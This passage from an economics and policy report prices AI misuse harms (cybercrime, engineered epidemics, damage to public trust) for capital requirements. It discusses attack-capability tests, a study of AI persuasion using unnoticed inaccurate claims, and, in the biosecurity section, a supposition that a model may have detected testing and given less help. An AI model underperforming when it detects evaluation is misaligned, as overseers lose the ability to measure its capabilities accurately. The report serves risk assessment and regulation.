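expected annual harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The product N × P × h is the same as SaferAI's, except that N combines attackers and attempts into one number. The $500 billion is divided among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the compromise of national systems.

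Take ransomware attacks on large organisations. The baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each:

50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion

Now suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues assume that attempts rise by 10%, or 5,000. For the success rate of these extra attempts they use a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, which the model completed in six of ten trials:

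5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Each number in the second calculation is uncertain, and changing any of them would change the result substantially. The test measures skill on a simulated network, not success in real crimes. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying probabilities for the separate steps, most of them taken from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, and got 8.4%. That rate would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They leave the sevenfold gap unresolved. The $12 billion could also be too low, because it covers only the extra attempts. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the model, and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, they would cause a further $20 billion of harm.

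The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of it comes from phishing, simple malware and other high-volume crimes by less skilled attackers. That share results from how Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion. They say the division was a modelling choice, and they chose the ten rows to sum to $500 billion.

Their benchmark is $1 billion a year. To get from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to the model to about 1.5% of what they would have if it were open to the public:

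$1 billion / $67.9 billion = 1.47%

The allowed exposure depends on the baseline, because every dollar figure in the model is proportional to it. The allowed exposure is about 7% with a baseline of $100 billion and about 0.7% with $1 trillion. Using only the losses reported to the FBI as the baseline gives an added harm of about $2.3 billion and an allowed exposure of 44%. Anterola and colleagues consider that baseline far too low, but the result shows that the safety requirement depends much more on an estimate of ordinary crime than on anything about the AI.

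They also estimate the added harm for different ways of releasing the model:

| Who can use the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone can use it on the company's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The same, with filters on dangerous requests | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
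| Only vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Only the company's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The first three rows are above $1 billion under every baseline. Most of the difference between the rows comes from assumptions. For example, Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting reduces the least skilled criminals' exposure to a thousandth of the public level, and state attackers' exposure to 9% of it. They cite no measurements for these figures and describe them as targets for an auditor to check. So the result that public access exceeds the benchmark is fairly robust within the model, but the result for vetted access, which stays below it, is not.

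None of these figures is a tail measure. The $67.9 billion is an expected loss, which the Basel loan formula subtracts when calculating capital, and third parties worldwide bear that loss.

### What the dollar total mixes and leaves out

Amounts in the same currency can measure different things. The $500 billion includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and what organisations spend on defence. Firms pay for security staff and software whether or not anyone breaks in, but the model spreads the whole total across successful attacks. Defence spending in the model therefore rises in proportion to the number of successful attacks, which might not happen in practice. Similarly, a firm would count the full ransom it paid as a loss, but an economist measuring the cost to society might not, because the criminal gains what the victim loses.

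The $500 billion estimate excludes stolen intellectual property and damage to reputation because these are harder to measure. The $10.5 trillion projection includes intellectual property, along with regulatory penalties, which are payments to governments. Part of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from what they count, and better data about crime could not close that part.

The $67.9 billion and the $1 billion it is compared with measure different things. The $1 billion comes from California's SB 53 and refers to property damage from a single incident. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total across many incidents, and most of it comes from crimes that cost thousands of dollars each, or at most a few hundred thousand. A model could therefore add $67.9 billion a year without ever causing an incident that the law would call catastrophic, while a $1 billion incident once in a hundred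 years would add only $10 million a year to the expected total. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as an order of magnitude.

The calculation also counts AI's help to attackers but assumes defenders gain nothing from it. If defensive AI offset all the added phishing and other high-volume crime, $18.25 billion would remain, most of it from attacks on large organisations. That is still well above $1 billion, but the assumption about defenders is least plausible for the crimes that make up most of the total.

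Some harms of cybercrime are not priced in any of these estimates. *Sovereign by necessity* recounts how Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a ransomware campaign against its government in 2022, and how ransomware has halted health services elsewhere. SaferAI's researchers note that attacks can cause deaths or psychological harm, but for simplicity they model only economic damage. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, describes a slower harm, in which cybercrime funds organised crime and creates a continuing risk in some countries that criminals will capture the state. The loss totals don't reflect this risk because they count stolen money the same way regardless of who receives it or how they use it.

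### A threshold that needs no dollar figure

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard that does not use these calculations, and they say it would stand even if all the dollar figures were revised. A model would need extra safeguards once it can complete the 32-step simulated attack, with a fixed computing budget, at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model before 2026 had completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten trials and Claude Mythos Preview in six. Stricter levels would cover models that find unknown software flaws on their own, and then models that break into well-defended organisations from start to finish.

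In the paper's calibration, a publicly available model that fails every trial still adds about $49.9 billion a year in losses, because it helps with high-volume crimes. A $1 billion limit would treat that model and Claude Mythos Preview the same, since each adds about fifty times that amount or more. A regulator can conclude from the dollar estimates that public access to either model is expensive, but not at what point between the two the danger changes.

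One lucky run can decide the test, although Anterola and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. They chose the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One completion in ten trials gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A model that really succeeds 5% of the time would complete none of ten trials about 60% of the time. The number of trials therefore matters as much as the threshold, as does the computing budget, because models complete more of the attack when they may use more computation and the gains have not levelled off.

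Still, an auditor can repeat this test, and companies can agree on whether a model completed it even if they disagree about the cost of cybercrime. For biological misuse, Anterola and colleagues count casualties instead of dollars, and they found too little evidence to set any numerical threshold.

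## Putting a money value on deaths from AI misuse

Putting deaths in the same loss distribution as ransom payments requires deciding how much money each death adds to the total. Governments routinely make this decision when they consider whether a road guardrail or a limit on soot is worth its cost. Most use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death.

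That definition covers only small changes in risk, such as the risk a worker accepts on a building site or the reduction in risk from a better guardrail. The risk from an engineered epidemic might not be small for the people it reached.

### From a small risk to one expected death

Most VSLs come from wages. Jobs that kill more workers tend to pay more than similar but safer jobs, and the extra pay shows what workers accept for the extra risk. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one of them kills one more worker in 10,000 each year and pays $1,300 a year more. Ten thousand workers in the dangerous job receive $13 million extra between them, and on average one more of them dies:

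VSL = extra pay / extra risk = $1,300 / 0.0001 = $13 million

In *Rethinking the Value of Life*, a critique of the method, Broughel does the same calculation for a worker who wants at least $100 to accept a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and arrives at $10 million. Neither worker has agreed to die for the calculated amount.

Jobs differ in more than their risk of death, so economists compare thousands of workers and adjust statistically for factors such as education and industry. The VSL still includes the effect of anything they fail to adjust for, such as extra pay for dirty conditions in dangerous jobs. Workers also can't demand extra pay for a danger they don't know about.

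Researchers can avoid relying on labour-market data by surveying people about what they would pay for a given cut in risk. Surveys can cover dangers that no job carries, such as a new disease. But people often offer similar amounts for very different cuts. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and also $100 to remove a risk twice as large, has a VSL of $10 million by the first answer and $5 million by the second.

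Richer people pay more for safety, so economists adjust a VSL for income:

new VSL = old VSL × (new income / old income)^e

Here e is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. US agencies use this formula to update their values. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) started from $9.1 million for 2012 and has reached $14.2 million for 2025, a rise of 56%. Consumer prices rose by roughly 40% over those years, so the rise after inflation was about 11%, which reflects growth in real incomes.

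### What US agencies use, and what they have dropped

The $14.2 million figure took effect in March 2026. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) puts the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) figure at roughly $11.7 million. The agencies' figures differ because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations, doesn't set a number. OMB's 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, cites studies that found values from $1 million to $10 million but doesn't choose among them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

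The uncertainty around any one agency's value is also wide. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) required analysts to test their results with a low value of $5.2 million and a high value of $12.9 million. If that range had grown in line with the department's central value, it would now be about $8 million to $20 million.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission briefly doubled the VSL for people under 18, to as much as about $26 million according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites W. Kip Viscusi, an economist known for his work on the VSL, who had told the Commission that its approach had "no sound rationale". If a quarter of an epidemic's victims were children, the doubling would have added 25% to the monetary value assigned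 to the deaths.

Some economists divide the VSL by the years a person has left to get a value per year of life. A VSL of $13 million spread over 40 remaining years gives $325,000 a year. At that rate, a million deaths would count as $3.25 trillion if the victims had ten years left and $19.5 trillion if they had 60. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should consider both measures but should not vary the VSL itself by age. Broughel recounts that when the EPA tried a lower value for people over 65 during the George W. Bush administration, critics called it a "senior death discount".

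OMB replaced the 2003 circular in November 2023, and the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024. In January 2025, the White House executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* required OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. OMB did so in February (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

For AI misuse, the return to the 2003 version of Circular A-4 matters mainly because of deaths abroad. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, explains in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that the old circular has agencies focus on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. The 2023 version gave agencies more room to count those effects. LawAI, a legal research institute, had welcomed a footnote in the draft that encouraged analysts to consider what catastrophic risks might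 cost future generations, and had asked OMB to go further, but the return to the 2003 circular has made this moot.

In January 2026, EPA announced that it would no longer put a money value on the benefits of reducing two major pollutants, fine particles and ozone. In its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) argued that its past figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", because of uncertainty about how pollution affects health at low concentrations, how to value deaths, and much else. It will still estimate the emissions in tons.

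The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026) reports that under President Biden the agency expected its rule on fine particles to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032. At $11.7 million each, that is about $53 billion. EPA says that not monetizing an effect is different from ignoring it. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under Biden, replied that it could publish a range, as it had done before (Hirji, in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits in setting*). Goffman's argument is stronger, since a range would have dealt with false precision. However, the law may not require one. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the same office under Bush, told NPR that courts have not settled how EPA must weigh benefits against costs, according to his law firm, Bracewell (2026).

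The turbine rule shows how a harm drops out of a dollar total when it is no longer given a money value. In its summary of costs, EPA estimates the rule's net savings between 2025 and 2032 at $33.8 million to $87 million, discounted at 3%. In the same analysis, it estimates that nitrogen oxide emissions would be 41 to 88 tons higher in 2027 and 15 to 296 tons lower in 2032. These changes don't affect the dollar total, regardless of their effect on people's health. A loss distribution for AI would likewise leave out any deaths that weren't given a money value.

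### One million deaths

In this illustrative example, there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone uses AI to cause an epidemic that kills one million people, and there are no deaths otherwise. Each death is valued at $13 million, a round figure between the two agencies' values.

Loss in the bad year: 1,000,000 × $13 million = $13 trillion

Average loss per year: 0.5% × $13 trillion = $65 billion

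99% VaR: zero, because 99.5% of years have no loss

99% ES: half of the worst 1% of years contain the epidemic, so 0.5 × $13 trillion = $6.5 trillion

Economists designed the VSL for numbers like the $65 billion average loss. Spread over eight billion people, the risk of death is 1 in 1.6 million a year for each person. If everyone valued safety as Americans do, each would pay about $8 a year to remove that risk, for a total of $65 billion. Wage studies measure small trades of this kind between money and risk, so in that respect the average loss is well supported.

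Calculating expected shortfall requires the $13 trillion figure, which is harder to interpret. It is the total people would pay to avoid the epidemic if they knew that it was coming this year but not whom it would kill, rather than money that anybody would lose. Bank capital works because money can replace what a bank has lost. A fund of $6.5 trillion, or even $13 trillion, could compensate families and pay for hospitals, but it would not undo the deaths. A supervisor could still use the figure to rank risks or decide how much to spend on prevention, but it has little meaning as a measure of the reserves that would make a developer safe.

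### The same deaths in poorer countries

Broughel cites 2017 estimates by Viscusi and Clayton Masterman that put the VSL at around $100,000 in Ethiopia and above $16 million in Norway. The table shows the example recalculated with these values and with two other ways of counting. The risk is 0.5% a year throughout, so the 99% VaR is zero in every row.

| Where the deaths occur | Value per death | Loss in the bad year | Average loss per year | 99% ES |
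|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at the US value | $13 million | $13 trillion | $65 billion | $6.5 trillion |
| Norway | $16 million | $16 trillion | $80 billion | $8 trillion |
| A country with a tenth of US income, e = 1 | $1.3 million | $1.3 trillion | $6.5 billion | $650 billion |
| Ethiopia | $100,000 | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $50 billion |
| Worldwide, but counting only the 40,000 or so US residents | $13 million | $520 billion | $2.6 billion | $260 billion |

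The value per death in the third row depends heavily on the income elasticity, e. It would be $4.1 million instead of $1.3 million if e were 0.5, and $0.4 million if e were 1.5.

Many people find the Ethiopian figure offensive. Defenders of the method reply that a low VSL reflects how little money someone has to spend on safety, not what their life is worth. They also argue that using a low VSL protects poor people from having to buy more safety than they want. If a government makes farmers on $1,000 a year pay for American levels of protection, the farmers will have less to spend on food and medicine, which also keep them alive. Broughel makes a related point about regulations whose costs fall on low-income Americans.

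That answer works when the people a rule protects also pay for it, but here the developer pays. An Ethiopian family gains nothing from a lower capital requirement on an American company, and it never agreed to the risk. Income-based values would also give developers a bad incentive, because a system whose misuse mainly threatened poor countries would need about a hundredth of the capital. A company could cut its requirement by releasing a model first in the countries where deaths are assigned the lowest value.

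Using the same value for every death, wherever it occurs, removes the incentive and seems clearly the better choice for third-party harm. It doesn't settle how high that value should be. The million deaths come to $13 trillion at the US figure and roughly $2 trillion at a figure based on average world income, which is about a sixth of American income.

Another option is to keep the country values but give more weight to losses that fall on poor people. The 2023 circular allowed such weights for American households, using an exponent of 1.4. A household with a tenth of the reference income would have its losses multiplied by 10^1.4, or about 25. Applying the weights across countries, which was not their purpose, would turn the $1.3 million in the third row into about $33 million, two and a half times the value of an American death. The weights cancel out the effect of income only if e is also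 1.4. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not* objects for this reason that the weights would make protection unequal, given the current evidence on e.

Cordes thinks research shows that Americans value a dollar of benefit to foreigners at more than zero but less than a dollar. For harm abroad, he therefore suggests that a US agency could report the full foreign total as an upper bound and a reduced total as Americans' willingness to pay. This approach may be reasonable for a government spending its own taxpayers' money, but it is much less reasonable for a company that harms foreigners, since a bank must repay foreign creditors in full.

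Another problem with the Norwegian row is that a million deaths would be nearly a fifth of the country's population, so the risk to each person there would not be small.

### When the risk to each person is large

The 2003 circular warns that the VSL does not apply "to an identifiable individual or to very large reductions in individual risks". Broughel quotes this warning and calls the distinction between risks and lives semantic. He points out that when a rule saves two people, the government multiplies the VSL by two, which equals the total two million people would pay to each remove a one-in-a-million risk.

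He is right about the sum. But it adds two million small payments, and the size of the payments matters. Take an invented person whose wealth, including future earnings, is $1.3 million. Measure their wellbeing as wealth to the power 0.1, and count death as zero. For a risk of death p, the most they would pay to remove it and the least they would accept to bear it are:

most they would pay = $1.3 million × (1 − (1 − p)^10)

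least they would accept = $1.3 million × ((1 − p)^−10 − 1)

When p is tiny, both come to $13 million × p, which is the ordinary VSL calculation. They separate as p grows:

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay | Least they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,000 | $1,625 | $1,624 | $1,626 |
| 1% | $130,000 | $124,000 | $137,000 |
| 10% | $1.3 million | $0.85 million | $2.4 million |
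| 50% | $6.5 million | $1.3 million | $1.3 billion |

The pattern is the same whichever formula for wellbeing is used, though the exact figures vary. As the risk of death grows, the amount people would pay to avoid it levels off because they can't pay more than they have, while the figure calculated from the value of a statistical life (VSL) keeps rising. The compensation they would demand for accepting the risk isn't limited by their wealth.

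One million deaths spread over the whole world is a 1-in-8,000 risk for each person, and at that risk the three columns agree to within $2. In a country of ten million people, the same toll is a 10% risk, and the columns differ by a factor of almost three. The usual complaint that the VSL breaks down for mass deaths is therefore too general, because the breakdown depends on the share of the population that dies.

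Economists can value a risk by what people would pay to avoid it or by the compensation they would accept for bearing it, and they usually choose based on who has what rights. They use the first amount if the public must buy its safety from developers, and the second if people have a right not to face a risk that somebody else created. The second case fits an epidemic that a stranger causes with a company's product. Compensation is also the larger amount, and it grows without limit as the risk approaches certainty, so pricing human extinction is a separate problem.

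### Costs that the death count leaves out

A disaster that kills a million people also makes the survivors poorer, which can lower the value assigned to each death. If survivors' incomes fall by 20% and e is 1, the VSL also falls by 20%, from $13 million to $10.4 million. The million deaths are then valued at $10.4 trillion, which is $2.6 trillion less than if incomes had not fallen, even though the disaster is worse. An analyst can avoid this by basing the VSL on incomes before the disaster and entering the lost income as a separate cost.

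Costs counted separately from deaths can exceed the value placed on the deaths themselves. Friedman's $16 trillion figure for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States matches an estimate that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers published in 2020. They assumed about 625,000 deaths at $7 million each, or $4.4 trillion. They put lost output at $7.6 trillion and attributed the rest to lasting illness and damage to mental health.

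Costs other than the deaths themselves came to almost $19 million per death. At that rate, the million hypothetical deaths would add $19 trillion and raise the 99% ES from $6.5 trillion to about $16 trillion. The rate would not hold for every disease. An illness that infected few people but killed most of them would cause less absence from work per death, though possibly more fear. Adding these costs to the VSL also double counts some losses, because the VSL already includes part of what the dead would have earned.

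Costs may not stay proportional to deaths. If enough of the people who run hospitals, power stations and food supplies die or stay at home, people will also die of other causes, and the death toll from the disease will understate the harm. Nobody has a good estimate of how many deaths or absences this would take. This uncertainty matters more than the choice between a VSL of $11.7 million and one of $14.2 million, because an error in the VSL changes the total by a fixed proportion, whereas a collapse of these services could multiply it many times.

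### Do people pay extra to avoid many deaths at once?

An event that kills a thousand people gets far more attention than a thousand separate fatal accidents, so perhaps each death in a catastrophe should count for more. Economists call this extra weight a catastrophe premium. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants contain a strong version of it. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, so the allowed number of expected deaths falls tenfold. The rule was not written for an epidemic that kills a million people, but if applied to one, it would weigh each death 100,000 times as heavily as in an accident that kills ten.

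Research on people's preferences gives the premium for large events less support. In *Valuing Risks of Death from Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (2009), Viscusi asked Americans to choose between policies that would prevent different kinds of death. They valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural disaster death, but about the same as preventing a traffic death. If a premium for large events explained their answers, they should have valued preventing a natural disaster death more highly than preventing a traffic death.

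Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes had reached a similar result in Britain in 1995, when they compared safety on the London Underground with safety on the roads. People were willing to pay about 50% more to prevent a death on the Underground than one on the roads. The researchers found no sign that this was because Underground accidents kill many people at once. The difference seemed to come from circumstances such as having no control over the danger.

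It is also unclear whether a premium on deaths that occur together would be rational. Suppose a town has 1,000 people. In one case, each resident has an independent 10% chance of dying this year, so around 100 will die. In the other, there is a 10% chance that everybody dies together. Each resident's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases. Someone who wants to preserve the town will prefer the first, but someone who cares about equal treatment may prefer the second, because the residents share one fate and nobody is left to grieve.

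The wish to preserve the town is a real reason for a premium, and it becomes stronger as the share of people who die rises. But it concerns the loss of a community, so an analyst who has already added a cost for social collapse would count that loss twice by also adding a premium. Neither survey asked about anything near a million deaths, so they can't rule out a premium at that scale. Still, the evidence does not justify doubling the value per death by default, which would raise the 99% ES in the example from $6.5 trillion to $13 trillion.

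Viscusi's survey suggests that the ordinary value of a statistical life (VSL) already fits deaths from a malicious attack fairly well, so deliberate killing may not need a premium separate from any for the number killed. His respondents treated terrorism deaths as worse than storm deaths but as bad as traffic deaths. Most VSL estimates come from workplace accidents, which are closer to traffic deaths than to storm deaths.

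### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

The 0.5% in the example is invented, but forecasters have published figures of a similar size. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Adding safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders lowered it to 0.4%. The institute reported that OpenAI's o3 already appeared to match such a team on that test.

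These answers go straight into the calculation. The question sets a floor of 100,000 deaths, so at $13 million each the loss is at least $1.3 trillion:

| Forecast | Yearly chance | Average loss per year, at least | 99% VaR | 99% ES, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI capability | 0.3% | $3.9 billion | zero | $390 billion |
| With it | 1.5% | $19.5 billion | $1.3 trillion or more | $1.3 trillion |
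| With it and both safeguards | 0.4% | $5.2 billion | zero | $520 billion |

The VaR jumps from zero to more than a trillion dollars because the forecast probability crosses 1%. The ES changes much more smoothly, but it depends on how many people die beyond the first 100,000, which the question doesn't cover.

The capability adds 1.2 percentage points, or at least $15.6 billion a year on average. That minimum is less than a quarter of the $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues calculated for the cybercrime that a publicly available model would add. If the typical epidemic killed a million people, the figure would be $156 billion, more than twice the cybercrime total. Whether epidemics or cybercrime look like the larger problem can therefore depend on the typical death toll, which the forecasters did not estimate. The forecasts also cover human-caused epidemics of every kind, including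 accidents, and they are for the whole world, with no way to divide the risk among developers.

Anterola and colleagues explain why forecasts of biological harm are hard to check. Their formula has the same three factors as the one for cybercrime, where incident reports and realistic tests provide evidence for all three. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed a complete modern attack succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. The probabilities are expert judgments, with no record of outcomes to check them against.

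Evidence on how much AI helps is also limited. Anterola and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by the research organisation RAND, which used models that are now old and found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and those written with only the internet. In Anthropic's more recent trials, access to Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores on laboratory plans by a factor of 1.82, and access to Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning level. Evaluators then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help.

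Anterola and colleagues say that no published exercise has asked experts about each step of a complete attack, compared with a clear baseline without AI, using a method that companies share. They see no way to put a numerical limit for biological misuse into practice until one does.

Their formula measures the harm from each attack in casualties, because converting to dollars would add a parameter that people dispute. They accept that anyone who wants dollars can multiply by a value of a statistical life (VSL). Leaving out the dollar value removes the disagreement between $100,000 and $16 million per death, but an estimate in casualties still needs the number of attempts and their chance of success, just as an estimate in dollars does.

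The limit they sketch for the future would take effect when experts' estimates implied that a model multiplies an attack's chance of success by more than a preset factor, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. The increase would also have to be concentrated in the steps that now hold attackers back most. Because the limit would not measure harm, a regulator could apply it without pricing a death or guessing a death toll, but somebody would first have to produce the missing estimates.

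## Damage to public knowledge, trust and democratic institutions

Epistemic damage, the harm to public knowledge, has no unit comparable to deaths in an epidemic, which analysts can count before they debate the value of each one. The loss is spread thinly across the public, and hardly anyone can identify what they lost.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) criticized developers' safety frameworks for concentrating on catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons, and leaving out slow harms such as the decay of democratic norms. They thought AI-generated misinformation was already undermining social trust, though arguably not yet to an intolerable degree. Setting a capital requirement would mean converting that judgment into an amount of money.

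### The part that already has a price

Some of the damage is ordinary financial loss. In 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of his colleagues' faces and voices. A family that sends money to a cloned voice also loses a known sum. Newsrooms pay staff to verify recordings, and banks pay for stricter identity checks. An analyst can treat these costs like other cybercrime losses, as long as they don't double-count frauds already in the cybercrime total.

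The same incidents do damage that has no price. After a voice-cloning fraud, people trust genuine calls from banks and relatives a little less. Once voters know that anyone can fake a recording, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake. People with worse information also make worse collective decisions, for example about vaccination. In the extreme case, somebody manipulates an election and changes who governs.

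### Baseline, cause and value

To enter any of this in a loss distribution, an analyst needs three numbers:

loss = change from the baseline × share of the change that AI caused × value per unit

According to the Pew Research Center's series, about three-quarters of Americans in 1958 trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, compared with about a fifth in 2024. Most of the fall happened before 1980. Because trust can change this much for other reasons, estimating AI's effect requires a forecast of how trust would have changed without AI, and a small error in that forecast could be larger than the effect.

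Working out what share of the damage AI caused is harder still, because nearly everyone in a country is exposed to the same news. There is no similar group without AI to compare them with.

The monetary value of a unit of trust might not have a fixed sign. If a government lies and people stop believing it, trust falls but public knowledge improves. An analyst who priced every lost point of trust as damage would charge a developer for helping to expose the lie.

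*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that we can only assign probabilities to events we can describe and tell apart. Medicine took over a century to build the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let doctors count the harms of drugs. For frontier AI, the paper proposes that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and financial loss of each.

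Their model is an exercise for American terrorism insurers. It specifies the street corner in Atlanta where a radioactive car bomb explodes, and insurers estimate the property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation. This works because insurers already sell cover for all three. In a scenario where AI-written messages swung a national election, underwriters could estimate the cost of recounts and lawsuits, but they have no loss category for the harm of four years under a government that would otherwise have lost.

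### A measured capability without a measured loss

The best evidence of how AI can affect public opinion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

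AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages to human length closed the gap, but coaching against the AI did not. This suggests that its advantage lies in the volume of information it delivers.

This is a careful measurement, with a control group that isolates the effect of each conversation. To see how far it is from a social loss, suppose a campaign persuades 5% of an electorate to have one such conversation. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Across the whole electorate, opinion would move by:

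on the day: 5% × 12.9 = 0.65 points

months later: 5% × 1.9 = 0.1 points

If a rival campaign used the same model equally well, the two effects might roughly cancel out. If they didn't, an analyst would have to estimate how many votes the shift in agreement produced, whether those votes changed the result, and how much worse the new result was. Supporters of the winning side would count the change as a gain.

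In one experiment with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence above the control group's, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. These donations are the only sum anyone has attached to AI's ability to persuade, and few people would count them as a loss.

The findings on accuracy are more relevant to epistemic damage. The total number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely detect inaccuracy, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their conversation partner had made things up. But some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI persuasion could leave citizens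 better or worse informed, depending on what it replaces.

### The cost of putting it right

Economists have developed several ways to value things that nobody sells, mostly to measure damage to nature. The simplest is to use the cost of restoring what was lost.

Expressing harm to elections as a monetary loss has some appeal, because the cost of a rerun can be measured. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok, and the country voted again in May 2025. An analyst could use the cost of the repeat election as the loss.

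That figure would cover ballot papers and polling staff. It is a good measure of the harm only if the repair restores what people lost and they would rather pay for it than go without. Supporters of the candidate who had won the annulled round protested that the annulment was the real theft. Some voters may therefore have thought the rerun destroyed a legitimate result, even if others thought it restored one.

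No one knows how to repair a lasting loss of trust. Governments can fund media literacy classes or public broadcasting, but the budgets reflect what governments chose to spend and would be the same whether or not the programs worked.

### Prices in related markets

Analysts can also infer the value from a related market. Wage studies do this for the risk of death, and house prices can be used to value air quality, since buyers pay more for homes in places with clean air.

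*Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), by Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy, is a good example of measuring damage to public knowledge in money. They compared American places where a local newspaper closed with similar places that kept theirs, and found that local governments' borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 hundredths of a percentage point after a closure. On $100 million of debt, that is $50,000 to $110,000 a year. A likely reason is that without reporters watching, officials waste more money and lenders know less.

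This estimate has a baseline, a causal effect and a price, so it could go straight into a loss distribution. But it measures only the part of a newspaper's value that matters to lenders. It would not count the value of exposing abuse in a care home unless the abuse affected the local government's credit.

Economic growth offers a similar route to valuing democracy. Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over 25 years. Suppose the loss of democracy has the opposite effect, which is a big assumption, and the gap opens evenly. A country with an annual output of $1 trillion would lose about $2.5 trillion over the 25 years, before discounting:

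25 years × average gap of 10% × $1 trillion = $2.5 trillion

A regulator could use this as a lower bound. On its own, it would value a prosperous dictatorship as no loss at all.

Market behaviour can even make a collective loss look like a benefit. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues offered American students money to deactivate their TikTok accounts. The average student wanted $59 to leave while the others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. An analyst who looked only at individual choices would record a benefit of $59 per user where the users saw a collective loss. A shared information environment has the same structure, because nobody can buy a better one alone.

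### Asking people what they would pay

When market data can't be used to value a harm, economists can run a contingent valuation survey, in which they describe the harm and a programme that would prevent it, and ask whether the household would pay a given amount for the programme. This method can in principle cover values that people's behaviour doesn't reveal, such as the wish for a place or an institution to exist.

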